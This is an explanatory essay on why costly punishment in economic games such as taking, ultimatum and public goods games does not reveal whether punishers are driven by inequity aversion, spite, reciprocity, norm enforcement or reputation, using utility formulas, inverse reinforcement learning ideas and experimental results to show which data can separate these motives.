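# Why punishment choices do not reveal the punisher's motive, and which data can

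## Costly punishment, its possible motives and the problem of telling them apart

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another person's. Economists, psychologists and biologists study it because many of them think it helps explain how people cooperate with strangers. They mostly use small games played for real money. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) gave people in the United Kingdom and the United States a typical case. One player starts with 70 pence and a second with 50. The second player takes 20 pence from the first, which leaves the victim with 50 and the taker with 70. The victim can then pay 10 pence to have 30 pence taken from the other player and given to nobody, which leaves both with 40.

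If the victim pays, at least five motives would explain it. Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs, and the payment closed a gap of 20 pence. Economists call inequality disadvantageous for the person who has less and advantageous for the person who has more. Intention-based reciprocity is a wish to harm people who were deliberately unkind to you, and this taker chose to take. Spite is a preference for others having less, whatever they have done, and the taker now has 30 pence less. Norm enforcement means punishing someone for breaking a shared rule, here a rule against stealing, in order to uphold it for everyone. Reputation-seeking means punishing because of what others who learn of it will think or do. For example, people may hesitate to rob a player who is known to hit back.

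Reputation is the least likely motive in this game because the players were anonymous, and Claessens and colleagues left reputational strategies out of their analysis for that reason. Anonymity does not rule the motive out, however, because people can bring in habits from daily life, where others usually find out what they do. A punisher can also have more than one motive, such as anger at the theft and dislike of being poorer than the thief.

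### The games behind the evidence

The case above is a taking game. An earlier version, with the same prices in cents, appears in Raihani and McAuliffe's *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (2012). They pointed out that the victim of a cheat usually suffers a loss and falls behind the cheat at the same time, so either could cause the victim's anger.

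In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and a second accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Many researchers treat refusal as punishment. Someone who turns down £2 out of £10 gives up £2 to take £8 from the proposer, while someone who turns down £4 gives up £4 to take £6. A meaner offer is therefore more unequal, more unkind and cheaper to punish, which makes refusals hard to interpret.

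In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply and share equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, used groups of four and multiplied the pot by 1.5. In the condition with equal endowments, each player started with 240 units. If three players put in everything and the fourth nothing, the pot grows from 720 to 1,080 and each player gets 270 back. The free rider, who also kept the original 240, has 510. In the punishment stage, each player received 60 more units and could spend them on reducing the others' payoffs, by three units for every one spent. Andersson and colleagues pointed out that as long as free riding produces inequality and punishment reduces it, nobody can tell a wish to level payoffs from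 a wish to hit back at the free rider.

In all these games the punisher is a victim of the offence, which researchers call second-party punishment. In third-party punishment, the offence did not affect the punisher. Claessens and colleagues gave an onlooker £1.00 and two other players 70 pence each. When one took 20 pence from the other, the onlooker could pay 10 pence to remove 30 from the taker. The onlooker has no loss to avenge, so reciprocity in the sense above cannot be the motive. The other motives remain possible, including inequity aversion if the onlooker minds the 40-pence gap between the taker and the victim. *Severity over source*, a study of how offenders explain the punishment they receive, used a stealing game with a possible taker, a possible victim and an observer, and varied whether the victim or the observer could punish.

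The punisher pays a fee and the target loses a fine. Most of these experiments use a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3. When the fine is larger than the fee, every payment moves the punisher up relative to the target, so a player who wants to get ahead has a reason to punish even if nobody did anything wrong. At 1:1, both lose the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, wrote that they knew of no biological rationale for the 1:3 ratio. It resembles a fight between a strong and a weak animal, in which the strong one does great damage with little effort, but experimenters give this advantage to every member of a group.

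Many of the experiments are also one-shot, meaning the players meet only once, so the punisher cannot profit if the target behaves better later. But the punisher may still want to deter the target.

In the strategy method, experimenters ask participants in advance what they would do in each possible case. Claessens and colleagues asked everyone whether they would punish another player for stealing and whether they would punish that player for doing nothing. The second answer helps distinguish spite from reciprocity, because spite, unlike reciprocity, gives a reason to pay to punish a player who did nothing. A record of actual thefts and the responses to them would not include that answer.

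### What the punisher wants and what punishment does

A punisher's motive is what they want when they punish, while the function of punishment is what it achieves, or what it achieved often enough in the past for natural selection to favour it. Writers on punishment have often conflated the two. The biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker proposed an influential definition in 1995, under which an act counts as punishment only if the target afterwards behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher. Raihani and Bshary proposed defining punishment by the act alone, as one that lowers the immediate payoff of both parties, which leaves motive and function open.

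Early experiments found more cooperation in groups that could punish, and researchers concluded that fines reform cheats. But players also contribute more when the people around them contribute. In two-player studies that took this into account, being fined had no additional effect on whether a cheat cooperated in the next round. Targets who can work out who fined them frequently retaliate. Raihani and Bshary therefore argued that punishment can serve a competitive function, which they thought others had neglected. A fine can leave the punisher better off relative to the target even if the target never changes, and this advantage can matter when people compete mainly with those close to them.

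None of this shows what motivated the punisher. A victim can fine a thief in the hope of reforming him and fail. Anger that involves no thought of the future could have evolved because people left the angry alone. Evidence that fines seldom reform cheats is therefore evidence against reform being the function of punishment, but only weak evidence that a given punisher did not intend it. Raihani and Bshary often write of "strategic aims", which can mean function or intention, so it helps to check which one a study in their review measured.

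The evolved functions of punishment are hard to tell apart for much the same reason as its motives. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) compared the theory that punishment evolved to maintain a group's cooperative norms with the theory that it evolved to increase the punisher's own gains from cooperation. The behavioural data of the time fitted both, so the researchers had to look for situations where the theories' predictions differed.

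Some of the five motives can also be classed as deterrence or retribution, an older division. Deterrence aims to prevent future offences, either by the same offender (special deterrence) or by anyone who might be tempted (general deterrence). Retribution responds to what the offender did and deserves. Intention-based reciprocity is retributive. Reputation-seeking is a form of deterrence when the punisher wants to be left alone in future, but not when the punisher only wants to look trustworthy. Norm enforcement is forward-looking because it aims to uphold a rule, but many people who defend a rule also feel that breaking it deserves a penalty, and one act of punishment can satisfy both motives. Inequity aversion and spite are neither deterrence nor retribution, because they concern how much each person has, and the offence matters only because it changed those amounts.

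Someone who punishes only for special deterrence should target offenders who meant harm, can change and are likely to reoffend. The evidence that Raihani and Bshary collected fits this only in part. People respond to intentions, but they also punish harm caused by chance, and they punish in one-shot games and when the target never finds out. In one study, participants read descriptions of offences and judged whether the offender should be punished, and they paid little attention to the risk of reoffending. The evidence fits general deterrence somewhat better, since people in a two-player helping game invested more in punishment when future partners would hear of it.

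### Recovering a motive from choices

Machine learning researchers face a version of the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the estimation of an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. A reward function, which economists call a utility function, gives each outcome a number, and modellers assume that the agent tries to make that number as large as it can. Under this assumption, a victim who pays to punish a theft must put a higher number on both players having 40 pence than on having 50 while the taker has 70. The victim therefore cannot care only about their own money, but the choice does not show what else they care about.

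People can have several different reasons for the same act, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a basic ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. A motive or parameter is non-identifiable when different values of it predict exactly the same data. Some non-identifiability is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent behaves the same whether one writes its rewards in dollars or in cents, and that no experiment could or need decide between the two. They distinguish this from cases in which two reward functions really differ, where both make the observed behaviour optimal in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

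The five motives are of this more serious kind. A learner that sees only the game with starting amounts of 70 and 50 pence, in which victims punish takers and spare players who take nothing, cannot tell inequity aversion from reciprocity, because both predict those choices. The two motives predict different choices if the other player starts with 10 pence instead of 50. Taking 20 pence then leaves the victim with 50 and the taker with 30, and punishing would leave them with 40 and 0. A victim who wants to hit back would pay the 10 pence to punish, but one who dislikes inequality would not, because punishing would double the gap between them.

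It therefore helps to distinguish too little data from data of the wrong kind. If 30 victims out of 100 punish, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 21 to 39 per cent, and 10,000 victims would narrow that to roughly a percentage point either side of the observed rate. But the extra victims only improve the estimate of how often people pay to punish. 10,000 rounds of the 70-and-50 game reveal no more about why they pay than 100 rounds do, while a handful of rounds with a poorer taker would begin to show the reason. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the point by measuring how far the agent's best behaviour would shift if one component of its reward changed a little. If the behaviour would not shift at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment yields an estimate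 of that component. One cause is a situation that the agent can never reach, such as facing a taker who is poorer than the victim in the 70-and-50 game.

So far, the true motive has been among the candidates. Misspecification means fitting a model whose assumptions about the agent are false. Skalse and Abate focus mainly on assumptions about how reward relates to action. Most IRL methods assume that people choose the best option with some random error, but people depart from this systematically, for instance in how they weigh the future. A model is also misspecified if its list of possible motives omits the true one. This is arguably more dangerous than non-identifiability, because a careful learner can report a tie between motives it cannot distinguish, whereas a learner without the right candidate may find that a wrong one fits best and grow more confident in it as the data accumulate.

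Some uses of IRL do not require the true motive. Skalse and Abate prove that, under two common models of noisy choice, the ambiguity that remains after unlimited data is harmless if the model is correct and the learner applies the reward in the environment where it learned it. The guarantee no longer holds if actions lead to different outcomes than before. Some reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly are then as far from the true one as their distance measure allows. This is the worst case, and many changes will do less damage, but the learner cannot tell from the old data which kind of change it faces.

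Several projects treat sanctions as evidence from which machines could learn what a community approves of. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built artificial agents that see every sanction in their group, classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and have a built-in motivation to punish as the group does. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes sanctions as both evidence that a norm exists and a motivation to comply with it. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a sanction signals to everyone who sees or hears of it what is normative.

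This works if the punishers are enforcing norms. Raihani and Bshary report that in some societies players punish cooperators as often, or almost as often, as free riders. An agent that learned from those fines could conclude that the group disapproves of generous contributions. That conclusion would reasonably predict who will get fined, but it could be badly wrong about what the group values if the fines came from spite. It could also be right, if the group has a rule against outshining others.

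A system that only encountered situations already in its data could copy the recorded choices and ignore the motive. A system that acts in a wider range of situations will eventually encounter a new one, such as a poor person taking 20 pence from a richer one. If it has inferred that punishers dislike being worse off than others, it will predict that the victim won't punish the thief, but if it has inferred that they enforce a rule against stealing, it will predict a fine. The records of the 70-and-50 game support both inferences equally well.

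## How five different motives predict the same punishment

Economists write motives as utility functions, so we can calculate when each one leads to punishment. In the taking game, now measured in pounds, the victim's payoff x is 0.50 after the theft and the taker's payoff y is 0.70. The victim can pay a fee c of 0.10 to impose a fine f of 0.30 on the taker, so the ratio r of fine to fee is 3. Paying leaves both players with 0.40. The calculations below apply published formulas to this game and a few others, and are original unless the text credits a paper with the result.

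### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, proposed the best-known formula. For two players it is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The second term is the amount by which the other player is ahead, multiplied by α (alpha), which measures how much a person minds being behind. The third term is the amount by which the person is ahead, multiplied by β (beta), which measures how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also kept β between 0 and 1, because someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar. They put no upper limit on α.

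A victim who spares the taker gets 0.50 − 0.20α. A victim who punishes gets 0.40, because punishing closes the gap. So punishing is better if α is above 0.5. β doesn't matter because the victim is never ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's general rule is that someone who is behind will give up one dollar if this costs the other player (1 + α)/α dollars. At an α of 0.5, that is three dollars.

To fit refusals in the ultimatum game, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent 0.5, 30 per cent 1 and 10 per cent 4. In the taking game, the 40 per cent with an α of 1 or 4 would punish and the 30 per cent with an α of 0.5 would be indifferent, so the predicted share of people who punish is anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent.

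With more than two players, the formula adds up a player's gaps with each of the others and divides by the number of others. In a public goods game, this means that the same person may punish or not depending on what the others do. For example, three members of a group of four might contribute everything while the fourth contributes nothing, with each 1 spent on a fine taking 3 from its target. A contributor who punishes alone by spending 1 closes the gap with the free rider by 2, but falls 1 behind each of the other two contributors. The total gap is unchanged, so no value of α makes punishing worthwhile. If the other two contributors are also fining the free rider, Fehr and Schmidt's published condition implies that the third will join in once α + β is above 1.5.

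The formula also cannot explain punishment by the onlooker in the game that Claessens and colleagues used. The onlooker has £1.00, the taker £0.90 and the victim £0.50. If the onlooker paid the fee to punish, they would have £0.90, £0.60 and £0.50. The onlooker would lose £0.10, and the onlooker's total lead over the other two would rise from £0.60 to £0.70. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people compare themselves with each other player but do not care about gaps between the others, such as the £0.40 between this taker and the victim.

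Bolton and Ockenfels published a rival formula in 2000, in which people care about their own money and their share of the total, and like an equal share best. Punishing raises the victim's share in the taking game from 42 to 50 per cent, and whether that is worth 10 pence depends on the shape of a function that the theory does not specify. Their model does not easily explain whom people punish in larger groups. Fehr and Schmidt pointed out that a contributor whose share is below average can raise it just as well by fining a fellow contributor as by fining the free rider.

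### Spite

The simplest formula for spite is

U = x − σy

where σ (sigma) is how much a person would pay to cost somebody else one pound. Sparing the taker gives 0.50 − 0.70σ and punishing gives 0.40 − 0.40σ, so the victim punishes if σ is above 1/3. In general σ must be above 1/r.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used a richer version:

U = x + [(a + λb)/(1 + λ)] · y

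Here a is the person's altruism, where negative values mean spite, and b is how altruistic they believe the other player is. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much that belief matters. Levine fitted the model to the last of ten rounds of ultimatum games in four countries, and used another game to find out how altruistic the altruists were. His preferred values were a λ of 0.45 and a population in which 20 per cent have an a of −0.9, 52 per cent have −0.22 and 28 per cent have 0.29.

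In the taking game, the most spiteful group would punish anybody, even a known altruist, and the altruists would punish nobody. The middle group would put a weight of 0.22 on harming an average player, which is too little to make them punish, but 0.43 on harming a player as spiteful as the first group. They would therefore punish if the theft convinced them that the taker was that spiteful. They would look like people who return unkindness, although the theft matters to them only as evidence of the taker's character.

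Levine needed λ because fixed spite did not fit the data. The middle group accepted some demands for about $7 out of $10 and refused others. If spite is fixed, this implies that they put a weight of 3/7 on harming the other player. But people that spiteful should also have demanded $7 as proposers, because that demand was worth $3.71 to them and a demand for $6 was worth only $3.43. About half of the proposers demanded roughly $6. If proposers and responders were the same kinds of people, these proposals rule out fixed spite, although the refusals alone were compatible with it.

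### Reciprocity

Matthew Rabin published the first formal model of intention-based reciprocity in 1993. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in the survey *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, set out how it works. A player's kindness is what they gave the other player, compared with the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given, and divided by the distance between the two. If K is the other player's kindness and k is one's own, then

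U = x + K(1 + k)

When K is negative, a person gains by making k as low as possible. In the taking game, the taker could have left the victim with 0.70 or 0.50. If the taker expected no punishment, the theft has a kindness of −0.10/0.20, or −0.5. Rabin's midpoint leaves out outcomes that are worse for both players, so sparing the taker has a kindness of 0 and punishing has a kindness of −1. The victim's utility is 0 for sparing and 0.40 for punishing, so the victim punishes. In pence, the same calculation gives 49.5 for sparing and 40 for punishing, so the victim spares the taker. Fehr and Schmidt criticised the formula for adding money to a number without a unit, which makes the prediction depend on the currency.

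Rabin's model covers two players who move at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger extended it in 2004 to games in which people take turns, and measured kindness in money. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the choice, their formula for the victim of an unkind act comes to

U = x − ρuy

where u is how unkind the other player was and ρ (rho) is how much the person cares about returning unkindness. The victim punishes if ρu is above 1/3.

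Both models also depend on what the victim thinks the taker expected. If the taker expected no fine, they chose between leaving the victim with 0.70 and leaving the victim with 0.50, so u is 0.10 and the victim punishes only if ρ is above 3.3. If the taker expected a fine, the choice was between 0.70 and 0.40, because the victim would also pay the fee. Then u is 0.15 and the victim punishes if ρ is above 2.2. A victim with a ρ of 3 would therefore punish only if they thought the taker had expected the fine. According to the survey, such models typically have several equilibria, each resting on self-fulfilling beliefs, and some of these equilibria seem highly implausible.

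Falk and Fischbacher's 2006 model measures kindness by how far ahead one player is of the other. A taker who expects no fine has an unkindness of 0.20. The gap counts for more if the other player could have prevented it, but it still counts if they had no choice. The model includes pure inequity aversion and pure reciprocity as special cases. That helps it fit the data, but a good fit does not show which of the two motivated the player.

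*A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* assumes that people enjoy reducing the payoff of anyone they think has harmed them or wants to. On this view, reciprocity is a form of spite that occurs only when provoked.

### Norm enforcement and reputation

In the simplest model of norm enforcement, punishing a violation is worth a fixed amount v to the punisher, whatever the fine. The victim in the taking game punishes if v is above 0.10. Similarly, if punishing brings a reputational benefit m from those who learn of it, the victim punishes if m is above 0.10.

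Fehr and Schmidt's survey compares punishing to buying a good, which people do as long as the benefit is greater than the price. It describes an experiment in which investors could assign punishment points to a partner who had abused their trust. When the points were free, almost all of the investors assigned as many as they could. When each point cost them one dollar and the partner two, most still punished, but less. Brain scans showed activity in an area associated with reward, and investors with stronger activity there when punishment was free spent more on punishing when they had to pay. This is good evidence that people want to punish, but we cannot infer their motive from a fall in punishment when the fee rises, because the fee enters the formula for every motive in the same way.

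Here are the gains from punishing for all five motives. The first line holds as long as the victim does not end up ahead.

| Motive | Gain from punishing | Condition in the taking game |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | α(f − c) − c | α above 0.5 |
| Spite | σf − c | σ above 1/3 |
| Reciprocity | ρuf − c | ρu above 1/3 |
| Norm enforcement | v − c | v above 0.10 |
| Reputation | m − c | m above 0.10 |

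If a victim has several motives and they simply add up, the condition is

0.20α + 0.30σ + 0.30ρu + v + m > 0.10

When a victim punishes, we learn only that this sum is above 10 pence. Motives that would each fall well short alone can exceed that amount together. For example, someone with an α of 0.2, a v of 0.03 and an m of 0.04 would punish.

### Why inequity aversion and spite look alike

More choices do not help if the ratio of fine to fee stays the same. With a fine of rc, the inequity-averse victim gains [α(r − 1) − 1]c and the spiteful victim gains [σr − 1]c. The two gains are equal whenever

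σ = α(r − 1)/r

At 1:3, for example, an α of 1.8 matches a σ of 1.2, and both victims gain 2.6 times the fee. Higher stakes do not separate them, because c multiplies both gains. Mistakes do not separate them either, because most statistical models assume that the chance of punishing depends on the gain, so two victims with the same gain have the same chance. Repeating the game cannot tell them apart if the ratio is always 1:3 and the punisher never overtakes the target.

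The inequity-averse and spiteful victims do differ at other ratios of fee to fine. At 1:1, only the spiteful victim punishes, for a gain of a fifth of the fee. The inequity-averse victim would lose the fee, because the fine does not close the payoff gap. Both punish at 1:2 and 1:5, but the spiteful victim gains more at 1:2 (1.4 times the fee against 0.8) and the inequity-averse victim gains more at 1:5 (6.2 times against 5). This is why experimenters vary the ratio.

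But varying the ratio only exposes strong spite. For someone who is behind, Fehr and Schmidt's formula can be rewritten as (1 + α)x − αy. Dividing this by 1 + α does not change which outcome the person prefers, and it gives

x − [α/(1 + α)] · y

This is the formula for spite with a σ of α/(1 + α). An inequity-averse person with an α of 1.8 therefore has a second spiteful twin, with a σ of about 0.64, who makes the same choices at every ratio if neither makes mistakes. Neither would punish at 1:1. The spiteful twin's gains are smaller by a factor of 2.8, so the twin would choose more erratically if both were equally prone to error. But a researcher who estimates each person's error rate from the same data cannot use this difference to tell them apart, because a lower error rate for the spiteful twin would cancel it.

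Every σ between 0 and 1 has an inequity-averse match of this kind. There is no match for people with a σ above 1, who would give up a pound to cost someone else less than a pound. Levine's limits on a exclude such people, so in his model, too, nobody punishes when each pound they spend takes only one pound from the target.

The ultimatum game has the same problem, even though every offer has a different ratio. Fehr and Schmidt showed that a responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). A responder with a spite weight σ of α/(1 + α) has the same cut-off. One could therefore relabel Fehr and Schmidt's α values of 0.5, 1 and 4 as spite weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5 without changing the predicted refusals.

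A test can separate inequity aversion from mild spite only if the punisher is ahead of the target at some point. The poorer taker from the previous section has 0.30 after the theft, while the victim has 0.50. A spiteful victim still gains 0.30σ − 0.10 from punishing, but an inequity-averse victim loses the fee and another 0.20β.

Even this relies on β not being negative. Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people have a negative β, meaning they enjoy being ahead, but left them out because such people had almost no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the games the paper studied. If β equals −α, the formula describes spite, whether the person is ahead or behind. The two motives therefore differ only in what a person wants after drawing level, which a game that ends at 0.40 each cannot show.

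Fehr and Schmidt also worked out when people who enjoy being ahead would punish contributors. Under their formula, β must be −1.5 or lower in a group of four at 1:3, and they considered values of about this size implausible. Yet players in some societies punish contributors about as often as free riders. Either these players enjoy being ahead more than Fehr and Schmidt thought plausible, or they have a motive that the formula omits, such as revenge for an earlier fine.

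### What separates the other pairs

Reciprocity is even harder to tell from spite than inequity aversion is if only the payoffs can be changed. Spite multiplies the fine by σ, and reciprocity multiplies it by ρu, where u is the unkindness of the offence. If every offence in the data was equally unkind, the two motives give the same gain at every fee, fine and ratio when σ equals ρu. To tell them apart, the data must include differences in unkindness, for example because some players lost the same amount by accident or met someone who took nothing.

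Fehr and Schmidt (1999) also acknowledged that α and β in their model could stand for a concern about intentions as well as a dislike of inequality, since people judge intentions partly by how unequal the result is. They expected these parameters to stay the same only across games in which the other player had acted deliberately. A high α estimated from such games could therefore come from someone who does not mind inequality at all.

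Norm enforcement and reputation predict the same punishment as long as every act of punishment is equally visible. Suppose others learn of a punishment with probability q, and this would be worth M to the punisher. Then m is qM, which is a fixed amount like v if q never changes. Changing the audience should separate the two motives, but perhaps not completely. In a model of generosity described in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, Bénabou and Tirole assume that people also want to prove something to themselves. Someone who punishes to feel like a person who stands up to thieves is their own audience, even in an anonymous game. An experimenter cannot remove that audience, so this part of m would look like v.

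A fixed v or m is easier to distinguish from the other three motives because the gain does not depend on the fine. Either can predict the same choice as any of the other three at a single price, but not when the stakes change. Someone with a v of 0.15 would pay 10 pence to impose a fine of 30 pence, but would not pay 20 pence to impose a fine of 60 pence. A spiteful person with a σ above 1/3 would pay in both cases.

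This test assumes, perhaps wrongly, that norm enforcers do not care how large the fine is. Someone who thinks a thief should pay heavily would value a larger fine more. In Erlei's 2004 model, for example, a person wants to reduce the other player's payoff if that player has broken a norm of fairness. If enforcers have this kind of preference, changing the stakes does not reveal the motive, and researchers have to compare how people punish rule-breakers with how they punish those who were unkind without breaking a rule.

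The table shows what has to vary for each pair. Norm enforcement and reputation have fixed values here.

| Pair | What has to vary |
|---|---|
| Inequity aversion and spite | Whether the punisher is or ends up ahead; for strong spite, the ratio |
| Inequity aversion and reciprocity | The gap after the same theft, or the intention behind the same gap |
| Inequity aversion and norm enforcement | The gap after the same violation, or the fine at the same fee |
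| Inequity aversion and reputation | The gap with the same audience, or the audience with the same gap |
| Spite and reciprocity | Whether the target was unkind on purpose |
| Spite and norm enforcement | Whether the target broke a rule, or the fine at the same fee |
| Spite and reputation | The audience, or the fine at the same fee |
| Reciprocity and norm enforcement | Who the victim was, or whether the unkind act broke a rule |
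| Reciprocity and reputation | The audience, or the intention behind the same act |
| Norm enforcement and reputation | How likely others are to learn of the punishment |

### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's numbers

Fehr and Schmidt claimed in 1999 that the α and β values they had chosen to fit the ultimatum game were also roughly consistent with behaviour in other games. In a public goods game with punishment, for instance, the values implied that 61 per cent of groups would contain enough willing punishers to sustain full cooperation, and about 80 per cent of players did contribute everything. They calculated the 61 per cent figure by assuming that α and β were perfectly correlated, which they admitted was not fully realistic.

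Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study to argue that experimental economists should tighten their standards. They objected that the ultimatum data did not determine the values, and that the comparison with the public goods game used the version with higher cooperation, in which groups stayed together. They also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the values to suit new data. Three later papers on contracts had replaced the four types with two, 60 per cent selfish and 40 per cent with an α of 2, and people's choices did not split 60 to 40. Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behaviour by social norms that people bring to the laboratory and that the experiment's framing triggers.

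Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009) that they had never claimed the ultimatum data picked out a single set of values, and had called the test "rather crude" at the time. They had used two types because the contract games were too tedious to solve with four, and had used the same two in all three papers. The results were mixed. In one experiment, the model predicted an average effort of 5.4 and the workers averaged 5.2, but it predicted an average bonus of 6.2 and employers paid 10.4. They objected to the alternative on the grounds that a theorist who may choose the norm after seeing the result can explain any result.

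Eckel and Gintis (2010) took their side and cited many experiments in support of inequality aversion. Binmore and Shaked answered in a rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims.

Binmore and Shaked were right that the data left the values open, and the choice of values can affect predictions. Moving from four types to two changes the predicted share of victims who punish in the taking game from between 40 and 70 per cent to exactly 40. Fehr and Schmidt's objection to explanations by norms is also strong, and it applies to v. A modeller who can choose a different v for every act can fit any record of punishment, so the theory is testable only if something other than the punishment shows what the norm is. Their own model is also open to this complaint. In the public goods game with punishment, it allows any level of contributions,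 from nothing to everything, and they used this to argue that lower cooperation among strangers did not contradict it.

The two sides mostly argued about how well inequity aversion fits the data, but a good fit would not have shown that it was the motive. In their reply, Fehr and Schmidt themselves did not count the contract results as evidence that inequity aversion exists as a motive. They wrote that testing this would take experiments in which different motives predict different behaviour. The ultimatum refusals from which they took their values of α do not provide such a test, because mild spite predicts every one of them equally well.

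## Experiments that change the payoffs

Experimenters can separate inequity aversion from a wish to hit back by varying how rich the thief is, as Raihani and McAuliffe did in 2012. Every victim started with 70 cents and had 50 left after a theft. The other player started with 10, 30 or 70 cents and had 30, 50 or 90 after stealing 20. The victim could then pay 10 cents to remove 30 from the thief. An inequity-averse victim should pay only when the thief has 90 cents, which is more than the victim has.

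The 560 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The 280 in the victim's role each decided once whether to punish a partner, who either had or had not stolen. On average, 24 per cent punished when the partner had stolen and 12 per cent when the partner had not. Theft clearly increased punishment only when it left the victim with less money than the thief. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that inequity aversion, not a desire to reciprocate losses, was driving the punishment.

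That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small experiment. The 280 victims were spread over six conditions, about 47 in each. A larger experiment later found that theft raises punishment from 4 to 19 per cent even when the thief does not get ahead. If the true effect is that size, a standard calculation shows that a comparison of two groups of 47 would miss it more than a third of the time.

The fixed fine also made revenge unattractive to anyone who dislikes being ahead. A thief who had 30 cents ended up with nothing and one who had 50 ended up with 20, while the victim kept 40. A victim could have wanted revenge and still found these outcomes too harsh.

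### Punishing thieves who are not ahead

Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, repeated the 20-cent theft with 4,912 participants in the United States. The 2,456 victims started with $1.10 and could buy up to four punishment points at 5 cents each. Each point removed 15 cents from the other player for some victims and 5 cents for others.

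At the 1:3 ratio, punishment rates were 4 per cent for players who had taken nothing, 19 per cent for thieves who had not got ahead of their victims, and 34 per cent for thieves who had. Inequity aversion cannot explain the 19 per cent. Bone and Raihani called the other motive revenge, but a desire to enforce norms would produce the same result, because the theft was unkind and also broke a common rule.

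They suggested several reasons why the 2012 result was different. A fall from $1.10 to $0.90 may feel larger than one from $0.70 to $0.50, because the first digit drops from one to zero. The earlier experiment also included people in India, and its cheapest punishment cost 10 cents rather than 5, though they doubted that the difference in cost mattered.

Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016), in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, tested such explanations with 2,400 new participants. They went back to a fee of 10 cents and a fine of 30 cents, and gave victims starting amounts of $0.70, $1.10 or $1.30. When the thief was not ahead, 12, 16 and 10 out of 99 victims punished, and chance could easily produce these differences. Neither the first digit nor the size of the fee relative to the victim's money seemed to matter.

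Punishment rates differed by country. In the United States, 11 per cent of victims punished thieves who were not ahead and 27 per cent punished thieves who were. In India the figures were 19 and 50 per cent. Victims in India also punished players who had taken nothing far more often than Americans did, and about as often as they punished thieves who were not ahead. Bone and colleagues then reanalysed the 2012 data, in which 130 of the victims were in India and 97 in the United States. Again, victims in India had punished players who took nothing more often than Americans had, at 16 per cent against 3 per cent. The Americans had punished thieves more than non-thieves, but pooling the two countries had hidden this.

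This explains the disagreement fairly well, although the new experiment had only 176 victims in India, and the 50 per cent figure could be anywhere from 34 to 66. The participants also all used one website and may not resemble other people in their countries. The American results are more secure because they come from two large samples. Victims punished less in 2016, when they could not choose a cheaper fine, but falling behind raised punishment by 15 percentage points in one experiment and 16 in the other.

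Those increases are smaller than Fehr and Schmidt's model suggests. Their distribution of α implies that at least 40 per cent of victims who have fallen behind will punish because of inequity alone, but in the two American samples only 34 and 27 per cent punished for any reason. Some victims in 2016 fell 20 cents behind a thief who had started poorer, while others fell 40 cents behind one who had started level. If people punish out of frustration that someone has spoiled an equal division, the second group should punish more, but Bone and colleagues found no such difference. This result does fit Fehr and Schmidt's model, which predicts no difference because punishment narrows the gap by 20 cents in either case.

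### Punishment that cannot close the gap

At a 1:1 ratio, punishment costs the victim as much as it takes from the target, so inequity aversion gives the victim no reason to punish. When Bone and Raihani offered victims this ratio, 3 per cent punished players who had taken nothing, 6 per cent punished thieves who were not ahead and 10 per cent punished thieves who were. These rates are low, but victims were significantly more likely to punish a thief than a player who had taken nothing. Some people therefore punish for a reason other than narrowing the gap. Spite is an unlikely explanation, since anyone spiteful enough to pay at 1:1 would also punish players who took nothing.

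Either inequity aversion or a desire for revenge would produce the fall from 34 per cent at 1:3 to 10 per cent at 1:1, so the fall does not measure the share of punishment that inequity aversion causes. At 1:1, 5 cents buys only a third as much harm, so someone who wants only revenge also gets less for their money. In the formula for reciprocity, the value that ρu must exceed rises from 1/3 to 1.

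The amount people spent is more informative. If spite or reciprocity works as the simple formulas assume, each further point is worth as much to the victim as the last, so a victim who buys one should buy all four. An inequity-averse victim should stop at equality. At 1:3, 130 victims who had fallen behind chose to punish, and they bought the number of points that equalised payoffs more often than any other number. They were about as likely to buy equality when it was expensive as when it was cheap. But when the thief was not ahead, victims who punished bought the maximum more often than any other number. So the experiment contains good evidence for each motive. *Reciprocal, but inequality averse as well?* (Leibbrandt, López-Pérez and Spiegelman, 2023) examines the same mixture of motives for rewards as well as punishment.

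Victims may stop at equality for reasons other than inequity aversion. They may think a fair penalty leaves both players level, and Bone and Raihani speculated that targets might accept such a penalty more readily. Cost may also have kept victims from punishing more harshly. Bone and Raihani cite a 2010 experiment by Houser and Xiao in which harsher punishment cost no more than mild punishment. Unfairly treated players most often chose the harshest option, which put them ahead of the target.

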